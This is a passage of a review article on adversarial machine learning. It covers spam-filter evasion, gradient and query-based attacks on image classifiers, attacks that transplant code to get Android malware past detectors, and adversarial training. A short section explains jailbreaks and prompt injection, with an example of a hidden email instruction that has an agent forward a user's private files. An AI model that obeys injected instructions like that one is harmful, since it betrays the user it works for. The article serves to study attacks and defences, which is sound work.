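# Adversarial attacks and defences in security: can contact with attackers make models more robust and interpretable?

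## Learning systems that face attackers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that face attackers. These systems include spam filters, malware detectors, fraud detectors and, more recently, assistants built on language models. The attacker controls at least part of the system's input and gains when the system gets an answer wrong. Researchers study how attackers find a system's errors and what its owner can do about them.

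A spam filter is the simplest case. Many filters give every word a weight, positive if the word appears mostly in spam and negative if it appears mostly in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Its owner estimates the weights from a large set of labelled mail. A spammer can learn which words lower the total by opening an account with the same email provider, sending test messages to it and checking which ones reach the inbox. Adding a few dozen of these words to the end of an advertisement may bring it under the threshold without changing the sales pitch.

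Attackers who adapt to a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) undermine the usual way of judging it. Normally the developer holds back some labelled data, runs the classifier on it and counts the errors. The count predicts later performance well only if later inputs come from the same statistical distribution as the held-back data. This is roughly true for handwritten postcodes, because people don't change how they write digits to fool the classifier. Spammers do change their messages to get past a filter, so improving the filter changes the mail on which it will next be judged. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes this from ordinary drift, the change over time that any data may undergo. Methods for handling drift allow the data to change, but they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier.

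### Attacks, access and threat models

The spammer with the test account is carrying out an evasion attack, which changes an input to a trained model. A poisoning attack happens earlier, and plants or alters data that a model will learn from. For instance, a spammer might send thousands of messages full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that a filter that learns from them starts to block ordinary business mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the same division by stage of learning.

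Researchers also sort attacks by what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole system, as when a spammer has a copy of the filter's weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs, as with the test account. Many cases fall in between. For example, an attacker may know which features a detector uses but not how it weighs them. Most real attackers know less than white-box access assumes, and researchers assume it mainly to measure the worst case.

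A threat model specifies what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) assumes an attacker who wants a malicious Android app to pass as harmless, cannot tamper with the detector, and may add code to the app but never remove any. The paper notes that removing or disguising code is also feasible, but leaves it out of scope. A detector that withstands every attack in this threat model might therefore still fail against one outside it, and the same caution applies to every robustness figure in this field.

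### Keeping score

Dalvi and colleagues tested a standard spam filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. The filter's clean performance, meaning its performance with nobody attacking, was 94 missed spam messages and 2 blocked legitimate ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags, was 2 in 2,412, or about 0.08%.

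F1 rolls two other quantities into one. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are malicious (here 387 of 389), and recall is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags (387 of 481). F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to about 0.89 for this filter. Then Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer, who knew the filter completely, add up to 20 words to each message. All 481 spam messages got through. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal under a stated threat model and budget, was therefore 100%: the filter had caught 387 of these messages before, and the spammer freed every one. F1 fell to zero. The false-positive rate did not move at all, so an owner who watched only the complaints about lost mail would have noticed nothing.

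False positives matter because harmless inputs vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a malware detector scans a million harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones a day, and catches 95% of the malware. Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% produces 5,000 false alarms against 950 real ones, so about five alarms in six are mistaken. At a rate of 0.01%, there are 100 false alarms, and about nine alarms in ten are real. F1 can be misleading here because it depends on the mix of files in the test. The detector with the 0.5% rate scores 0.97 on a test set that is half malware, but 0.27 on the daily files.

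Blocking a legitimate message is also worse than letting spam through. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues penalised the filter 1 point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one. But lowering the false-positive rate makes a filter easier to evade. The owner lowers it by moving the threshold so that the filter needs more evidence of spam before it blocks a message, which leaves the attacker with less evidence to cancel. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, did most of their tests at a false-positive rate of 10%, briefly tried 5%, and found the filters easier to beat at the lower rate.

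### From spam filters to neural networks

The attack with 20 words was one move in a game in which Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer a cost for every change and a reward for every message that gets through. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a message past the filter, and gives up if those changes cost more than the reward. The filter's owner then responds with a new filter. For each incoming message, it calculates which original spam messages this spammer would have turned into exactly this text, and counts their probabilities towards blocking it. On the mailing-list data, this brought the number of missed spam messages back down from 481 to 93, with no false positives. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, the number fell from 408 to 164.

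These figures are impressive, but the filter's response works because it has an accurate model of the spammer. Lowd and Meek objected that the method assumes an attacker who has complete knowledge and an optimal strategy but doesn't know that the filter has changed. Dalvi and colleagues also tried a longer game, in which the spammer learned from each new filter, and the game never settled. Spammers adopt innocent-looking words, which stop being useful to them once the filter has learned from the spam that contains them, and become useful again after the spammers have moved on to other words.

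Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the attacker much less information, withholding the filter's weights. They trained two spam filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Naive Bayes treats each word as separate evidence. Maximum entropy fits all the weights together, and it missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes on clean mail. In the passive attack, the attacker guessed which words would make spam look legitimate by comparing public collections of spam with news articles and other ordinary text. In the active attack, the attacker took a delivered message and changed it one word at a time towards a blocked one, until a single word made the difference. The attacker then added each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message to see which ones got it through. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through,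 with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, no test messages | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Active, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that performed better on clean data was easier for an active attacker to beat, apparently because it gave large negative weights to many words. Sending 60,000 test messages is practical for an attacker, since Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter.

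One might have hoped that this was a weakness of filters that only add up weights. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, work that first appeared in 2013, showed otherwise. Their method applies to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. Write $g(x)$ for the score of an input $x$, with high values meaning malicious, and $x^0$ for the attacker's original file. The attacker looks for

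$$x^* = \arg\min_x g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max},$$

that is, for the most harmless-looking file within a fixed distance of the original. The search follows the gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest. Biggio and colleagues tried it on detectors of malicious PDF files that count structural keywords in the file. Deleting objects tends to break a PDF while adding them is easy, so they allowed only additions. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, five to ten added keywords were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who did not have the detector did nearly as well, by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the real one and attacking that.

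Neural networks at first appeared much harder to evade in these tests because the attack was weak. Their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. Once Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, evasion became far more likely. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits the work with first showing that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded.

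In the same year, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the weakness in image classifiers, where criminals had not been looking for it. The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. They always found one, and it was usually too small to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples, a name that now covers any input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. An attacker can practise on a substitute model because images altered to fool one network can also fool another. In a test with handwritten digits, images altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise somewhat stronger than the alterations never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times as strong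 as the alterations fooled it only 5% of the time.

Herzog and colleagues point out that many malware detectors still reduce a program to an unordered collection of features, much as old spam filters did with an email. They note that attackers still get past these detectors by adding harmless-looking content, the equivalent of the "good words" that spammers added to emails.

### Language models and agents

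A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is such a model with tools that let it browse the web, run commands or send email for its user. The model receives everything as text, including the user's request and any web page the agent opens, which gives attackers two different ways to target it.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model, for example by asking for instructions that the developer trained it to withhold and wrapping the request in a story until it complies. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read. An email might contain an instruction to forward the user's private files, which the agent carries out in the middle of an innocent task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose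 intent the attacker defeats, which is the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Marking which text came from the user could therefore help against an injected email, but it does nothing about a user who is the attacker.

In the older vocabulary, both are evasion attacks because they change the input to a trained model, and Nasr and colleagues treat them as instances of the problem the field had already studied for a decade. Algorithms that need little computation find errors in image models far better than people do, but according to Nasr and colleagues, skilled people still routinely beat automated methods at attacking language models. This makes an attack success rate even harder to interpret without its threat model. For example, two defences that let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of injections let through more than 95% when the attack adapted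 to the defence.

### Two claims about contact with attackers

The advice to expose a model to attackers early and often combines two separate claims. The first is that contact with attackers makes a model more robust, meaning that attacks under a stated threat model succeed less often, without an unacceptable drop in performance on clean inputs. The second is that contact makes a model more interpretable, meaning that a person can tell what the model relies on when it makes decisions.

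Early experiments give some support to the idea that training on attacks improves models. Lowd and Meek found that retraining two spam filters on spam padded with words typical of legitimate email brought both back to roughly their original performance. It was the only remedy they found effective. But they did not test what would happen if the spammer searched for new words to beat the retrained filters, and could only "assume (and hope!)" that owners retrain faster than spammers search. Szegedy and colleagues mixed fresh adversarial examples into the training of a small digit-reading network and got its test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a comparable network with ordinary training. This measures accuracy on ordinary digits, so it leaves open how the network would handle new attacks. Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs found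 in cryptography, and that people mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

Szegedy and colleagues also wrote in the same paper that neural networks learn "uninterpretable solutions", in which single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. This problem and the networks' vulnerability to attack may have the same cause. A model that relies on patterns no person would recognise is hard to interpret and easy to fool by changing those patterns, so training that removes them might help with both. That benefit can't be assumed, because the linear PDF detector was easy to interpret and still nearly defenceless. Anyone could read its weights, and Biggio and colleagues in effect attacked it by reading them and adding the keyword that counted most towards a harmless verdict. The detector's owners could learn from the attack that it relied on keywords any attacker could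 add, but this did not make the model itself more interpretable.

A model can have several kinds of contact with attacks. The easiest to arrange is with generated attacks, which a program finds by searching for inputs that the model gets wrong. In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on these inputs with the correct answers attached, so that it learns to do well against the worst change the threat model allows. A program can produce millions of such attacks, but only of the kinds that someone thought to include in the threat model.

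Red teams, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, are more likely to try attacks the designer didn't imagine, but they are expensive and vary in skill. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 participants through an online competition to attack defences for language models. Few developers could do this for every new version.

Data on real threats include malware that analysts have collected, phishing messages that users have reported, and records of past break-ins. These data show what attackers actually do, whereas attacks produced by a search program or a hired team may not. But they arrive late, include only the attacks that somebody noticed, and can be false. Lowd and Meek suspected that some of the Hotmail volunteers mislabelled their mail, a few perhaps on purpose. A filter that learns from its users' reports will also learn from the false ones.

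## How attackers search for errors

An evasion attack is a search for an input that the model gets wrong. The attacker needs an objective that measures how close an attempt is to succeeding, a set of changes to choose from, and some feedback on each attempt. For a spammer, the objective is a low spam score, the allowed changes are extra words, and the feedback may be anything from the filter's weights to whether a test message arrived.

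Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the search as

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's learned weights. $L$ is the loss, the number that training reduces, and it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ from the set $S$ of allowed changes. For images, $S$ usually contains every change that alters no pixel's value by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that a person still sees the same picture. In a targeted attack, which is harder than causing any error at all, the attacker wants one particular wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

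### Following the gradient

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which way to go. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ contains a number for each pixel that measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative, so every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

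Goodfellow and colleagues use a model that only adds up weighted inputs to explain why such a crude step works. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the total moves by 1. With a million pixels and the same average weight, it moves by 100, though each pixel still changes by only 0.01. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its effects on the total mostly cancel out.

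For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits. The same step made a neural network misread 89.4% of digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that neural networks behave much more like linear models than people had assumed.

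Neural networks aren't quite linear, however, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed image if the step has gone too far. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the limit $\varepsilon$ is 0.03 and each step is 0.02. Two upward steps would take the pixel to 0.54, and the projection puts it back to 0.53. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

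This kind of search could get stuck on a mediocre answer. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in many different places, but the loss was nearly always about the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture is the main argument for using PGD as a standard test. The evidence comes from two sets of small images, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that PGD might miss isolated, much worse errors.

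The conjecture also doesn't cover attackers who don't use gradients. Some defences leave a model's errors in place but make its gradient useless for finding them, which is called gradient masking. PGD then finds few errors and the model looks robust. Biggio and colleagues encountered a natural version of gradient masking when the flat score of their neural networks stopped the search.

### Searching with scores or labels alone

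An attacker with black-box access can learn about the model only by sending it inputs, called queries, and observing the outputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each output includes the model's score for every class. The attack changes the colour of a randomly placed square in the image, within the limit $\varepsilon$, and queries the model again. It keeps the change if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

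This attack is little more than organised trial and error, but on large image classifiers it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable attack of the time. On standard benchmarks it sometimes beat gradient-based white-box attacks. Masking the gradient doesn't stop it, because it never uses the gradient.

Another option is to estimate the gradient from the scores and then run PGD as usual. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a small random pattern $u_i$ to the image, then subtract the same pattern, and compare the two scores:

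$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[P(y \mid x + \sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i.$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to class $y$, $\sigma$ sets the strength of the patterns, and $n$ is their number. The sum adds patterns that raise the probability and subtracts those that lower it, so the average points roughly along the gradient.

Many real systems return only a label. A small change to the input usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Attackers can get around this by searching at the boundary between two labels, where a small change can switch the label. Lowd and Meek's active attack on spam filters already worked this way.

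*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an earlier method, the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has the wrong label and takes random steps towards the original, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. Each discarded step uses a query but gives the attacker no information. Chen and colleagues' attack uses the results of these failed steps too. It starts at the boundary, tries many small random steps, and adds up their directions, multiplying each by $+1$ if the label is wrong there and $-1$ if it is right. The sum estimates the gradient's direction, much as Ilyas and colleagues' formula does, but from yes-or-no answers. The program steps in that direction, then uses a binary search between the new image and the original to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

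Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder an attack becomes when the attacker gets less feedback. They ran targeted attacks on an image classifier with 78% accuracy and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.05. The label-only row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000.

| What each query returns | Attack success rate | Median queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
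| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding the scores thus forced the attacker to make more than 200 times as many queries but barely lowered the success rate. Whether that protects anyone depends on how hard it is to make so many queries. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time. At that rate, 11,550 queries take under seven minutes, while 2.7 million take 25 hours for a single image. An owner might also notice thousands of nearly identical queries and block the account. Chen and colleagues' method needs far fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, so a defence that relies on a slow search may not last.

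### Practising on a surrogate

The attacker can send fewer queries to the target model by completing the attack on a surrogate and then sending the result to the target. A surrogate is a substitute model, such as the one Biggio and colleagues trained on a PDF detector's answers. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021), a targeted attack that fools several surrogates at once is more likely to make the target model assign the intended label.

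Transferring adversarial examples from a surrogate model takes little effort but is unreliable. Ilyas and colleagues note that the examples often fail to transfer, especially in targeted attacks, and Chen and colleagues add that the surrogate may need careful design or some of the target's training data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) studied a wide range of classifiers and found that success depends mainly on the target's inherent vulnerability, which the attacker can't control, and on the complexity of the surrogate the attacker chooses.

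### From numbers back to working programs

All the image attacks above edit the numbers that the model receives, and an edited list of pixel values is still an image. A malware detector also receives numbers, but they only describe the program. Drebin, a widely used way of describing Android apps, records as a 1 or a 0 whether an app contains each of thousands of features, such as a permission, a web address or a call to a system function. An attacker can use a gradient search to find that changing a particular 0 to a 1 would make the app look harmless, but must then build an app that matches the changed list and still works.

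The inverse mapping problem is that a detector's software turns an app into a list of features, marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, but no general procedure turns a list back into an app. Changing a 1 to a 0 may mean deleting code that the malware needs. Changing a 0 to a 1 means adding code or other content, which tends to add other features too. A new function call, for instance, needs valid inputs, which may require more code. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these extra features side effects. If the attacker wants to change an app's features from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the finished program has the features $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the side effects. Side effects may help or hurt the attacker, who generally can't calculate them in advance.

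A problem-space attack changes the program itself. Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing one to specify four constraints, including available transformations, preserved behaviour and plausibility. Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make automatically, which might include adding code but not removing it. Preserved behaviour means that the changed program must still do what the original did. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so in practice the attacker runs tests on both versions and compares the results. Plausibility means that the program must look genuine to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check without asking people.

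The attack must also survive preprocessing, any routine clean-up of the program before the detector sees it. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on this point. It added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that lists the app's permissions and components, without changing how the app behaved. A defender could undo such changes by looking for permissions the app never uses.

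They also prove that if no allowed change to the feature list fools the detector, no change to the program will either. But a successful change to the list guarantees a working attack only if the attacker can produce every allowed list exactly, as one can with pixels. Success rates measured on feature lists alone therefore tend to overstate the danger, if the researchers have described the allowed changes correctly.

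The overstatement may be small when an attacker can evade a detector just by adding code. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplants them into malware. Each piece, which they call a gadget, contains the feature the attacker wants, the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs. On a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack got malware past both the original Drebin detector and a hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

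The arithmetic of such an attack is simple. Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious program a score of $+4$ and flags anything above 0. The attacker has a supply of harmless-looking features that each contribute $-0.9$. Four additions bring the score to $+0.4$, and the detector still flags the program. A fifth brings it to

$$4 + 5 \times (-0.9) = -0.5,$$

and the program passes. Everything that earned the original $+4$ is still there and still counts, but the additions now outweigh it.

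Side effects change the sum but don't stop the attack. If each transplanted piece brings along a feature worth $+0.2$, it contributes only $-0.7$ and the attacker needs six pieces. The hardened detector in Pierazzi and colleagues' test spreads its weights more evenly, so no single feature counts for much. If the best available feature contributed only $-0.3$, the attacker would need fourteen pieces. The attack would then take more work, but harmless code is easy to find.

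Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer of a standard neural network for malware detection also adds up contributions from the features, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. They cite an attack that inserted content into malicious PDFs and cut a well-known detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Another attack got phishing pages past the classifier that Chrome used at the time.

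### An attacker that learns from experience

Most of these attacks start from scratch with every new program, whereas a person who has got a hundred programs past a detector has some idea of what to try on the next one. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that keeps what it learns. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next action in any situation.

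In this strict threat model, the attacker wants Android malware to pass as harmless and can only add gadgets from harmless apps. The attacker doesn't know the target detector's design, features or training data, and sees only the label it returns. The attacker can make at most 20 queries per malware sample, compared with millions in the image experiments, but can practise beforehand on a surrogate detector trained on different data.

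At each step, the policy chooses whether to modify the program or submit it to the detector. To modify the program, it picks a gadget from a catalogue of between 1,739 and 4,804, depending on which features the surrogate uses. The policy loses one point for each modification and each submission that the detector catches. A submission that evades the detector gains more points than the attempt could have lost. The policy therefore learns to evade the detector if it can, using few changes and few queries. After training on the surrogate, it can be applied to malware and detectors that were not used in its training.

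McFadden and colleagues tested it on seven detectors: two linear ones, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and four based on neural networks. They trained each detector with three feature spaces (ways of describing an app), which had 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features, and on each of two years of data, making 42 versions. Pairing every version as surrogate with every version as target gave 1,764 combinations. The test malware came from the year after the target's training data, and the researchers used only samples that all the detectors had caught before the attack.

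The comparison included Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, the Android attacks AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid, and an attacker that made every choice at random, all using the same gadgets. In the matched setting, the surrogate and the target have the same design and features but different training data.

| Attack | Success, matched setting | Success, all combinations | Mean queries, all combinations |
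|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% | 7.4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 77.7% | 65.2% | 9.3 |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 10.6 |
| EvadeDroid | 69.7% | 56.6% | 11.7 |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% | 10.4 |

The random attacker got 59.4% of the malware through with no strategy at all, so most of the danger comes from having a good supply of harmless code and 20 tries. REPLICANT's learned policy adds about 19 percentage points. REPLICANT also beat the best earlier Android attack by 13.6 points, but the rival attacks normally rely on the target's confidence scores or full access to it, and here they had only the surrogate's scores. McFadden and colleagues also adapted five reinforcement-learning attackers from work on Windows malware, and the best of these came within 5.6 points of REPLICANT.

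Transferring the policy worked much better than transferring its finished samples. When the researchers used REPLICANT to create samples against the surrogate and sent them unchanged to the target, 43.3% evaded it, compared with 78.8% when the policy attacked the target directly. Feedback explains part of the gap, because a finished sample gets one try and the policy gets up to 20. But the policy overtook the finished samples within three queries on average. A finished sample may have only just crossed the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary may lie elsewhere, whereas the policy can keep adding code until the sample evades the target. The policy's success rate fell to 73.0% when the surrogate and target differed in design, features and training year all at once.

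These rates depend on the gadgets and the data. McFadden and colleagues normally counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it. When they required four, REPLICANT's success rate rose to 94.1%. They also calculated each gadget's effect on the feature list in advance and ran the attacks on these lists. The gadgets are real code, but Pierazzi and colleagues had warned that the same piece of code may have different side effects in different programs, so results on fully assembled apps could differ somewhat.

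The method needs a set of possible changes, a way to see their effects and a verdict to learn from, none of which is specific to Android. This is why similar attackers can learn to target language models, and why a defender can run REPLICANT against their own detector to produce training examples.

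## Adversarial training

A defender who can generate attacks can also train on them. Lowd and Meek did this once by retraining their spam filters on padded spam. Adversarial training repeats this process thousands of times. The developer attacks the current model, updates it to resist those attacks, then attacks the updated model. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate term, adversarial retraining, for the simpler approach of adding a set of adversarial examples to the original training data.

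Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging allowed change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$. The developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise this average worst-case loss. Ordinary training minimises the same average with $\delta$ fixed at zero.

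If the worst loss on an input is low enough, no change in $S$ can fool the model on that input. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. The formula also applies beyond images, and McFadden and colleagues use it for malware detectors, where $S$ contains the changes that leave the program working.

### One step of training

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and frogs. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. One step of training works like this:

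1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Attack each image. Move it to a random point within the limit, then take seven steps of PGD (the repeated gradient attack) with step size 2, keeping the model's weights fixed.
3. Calculate the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels of the originals.
4. Keep the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

The program then throws the attacked images away. By the time an image comes up again, the model has changed, so the program must attack the image again from a new random start.

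Step 4 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut. If $\delta^*$ is the worst allowed change, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y),$$

so a small step that reduces the loss on the worst input also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neural networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

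The attack takes up most of the computing time, because every PGD step runs the network forwards to get the loss and backwards to get the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one. Robust models also need to be larger. An ordinary model only has to separate the training images, whereas a robust one has to separate the whole region of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

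### Weak attacks and false confidence

A faster inner attack would reduce this computation, but any attack gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, because it may miss a more damaging change. Training can reduce this bound by correcting the model's errors or by changing the model so that the attack no longer finds them, and the training loss looks equally good in both cases.

Mądry and colleagues saw the second outcome when they trained networks with the single-step attack FGSM and a high limit on the size of the input changes. FGSM produces a narrow range of adversarial examples, and the networks learned to handle those but had no robustness against PGD. They also did poorly on clean images. With a low limit, the loss is often close to linear within the allowed region, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

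Single-step training can fail suddenly as the perturbation limit increases. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, an improved single-step method, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. At three of the four limits tested, the single-step models came within about a percentage point of the PGD models' accuracy under a strong attack. At the largest limit, the PGD model still classified 4.13% of the attacked images correctly, and the single-step model 0.00%.

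Testing with a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that tested its models only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that accurate.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever allowed change the attacker makes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because even a strong attack can miss changes that a better one might find. Certified methods avoid this problem by proving a bound instead of searching for attacks.

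### Why robustness can cost accuracy

A small linear model shows what adversarial training does to a classifier. Suppose the model adds up eleven features and chooses the correct class if the total, called the margin, is positive. One strong feature has the value 1, ten weak features have the value 0.1 each, and all the weights are 1. The clean margin is

$$1 + 10 \times 0.1 = 2.$$

If the attacker can move every feature by up to 0.2, the worst attack lowers all eleven. This takes $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$ off the margin and leaves $-0.2$, so the model gets the answer wrong. A model that uses only the strong feature has a clean margin of 1, but the attacker can reduce it only to 0.8.

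In general, with weights $w_i$, features $x_i$ and a limit of $\varepsilon$, the worst-case margin is

$$\sum_i w_i x_i - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

A feature with a positive weight therefore helps against this attacker only if its value is greater than $\varepsilon$. After the attack, each weak feature has the value $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which counts as evidence for the wrong class, so step 4 of the training loop lowers its weight. Once the weight reaches zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing the feature.

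The weak features were still useful on clean data. If something partly hides the strong feature in an image, so that its value is $-0.5$, the model with all eleven features has a margin of $-0.5 + 1 = 0.5$ and still classifies the image correctly. The model with only the strong feature gets it wrong, although nobody has attacked the image. The robust model makes more mistakes on clean images because it ignores evidence that is normally reliable but easy to fake.

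The size of this loss of accuracy depends on the attacker. With a limit of 0.05, the full model's worst-case margin is $2 - 11 \times 0.05 = 1.45$, compared with 0.95 for the strong feature alone, so the defender should keep the weak features. The two models are equally robust at a limit of 0.1, and above that the full model is worse. A developer who prepares for a stronger attacker than the model will face gives up accuracy without any benefit.

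Developers can also directly adjust the balance between performance on clean and attacked inputs. Bostani and colleagues found that in Android malware detection this balance depends on the ratio of adversarial to clean samples in training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained image models with TRADES, a loss function that balances the two.

The trade-off in the example applies to a fixed set of features. A larger network with more data could find new strong features and improve on both clean and attacked inputs. The example therefore doesn't show how much accuracy models in general must lose to become robust.

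### Image classification as a controlled test

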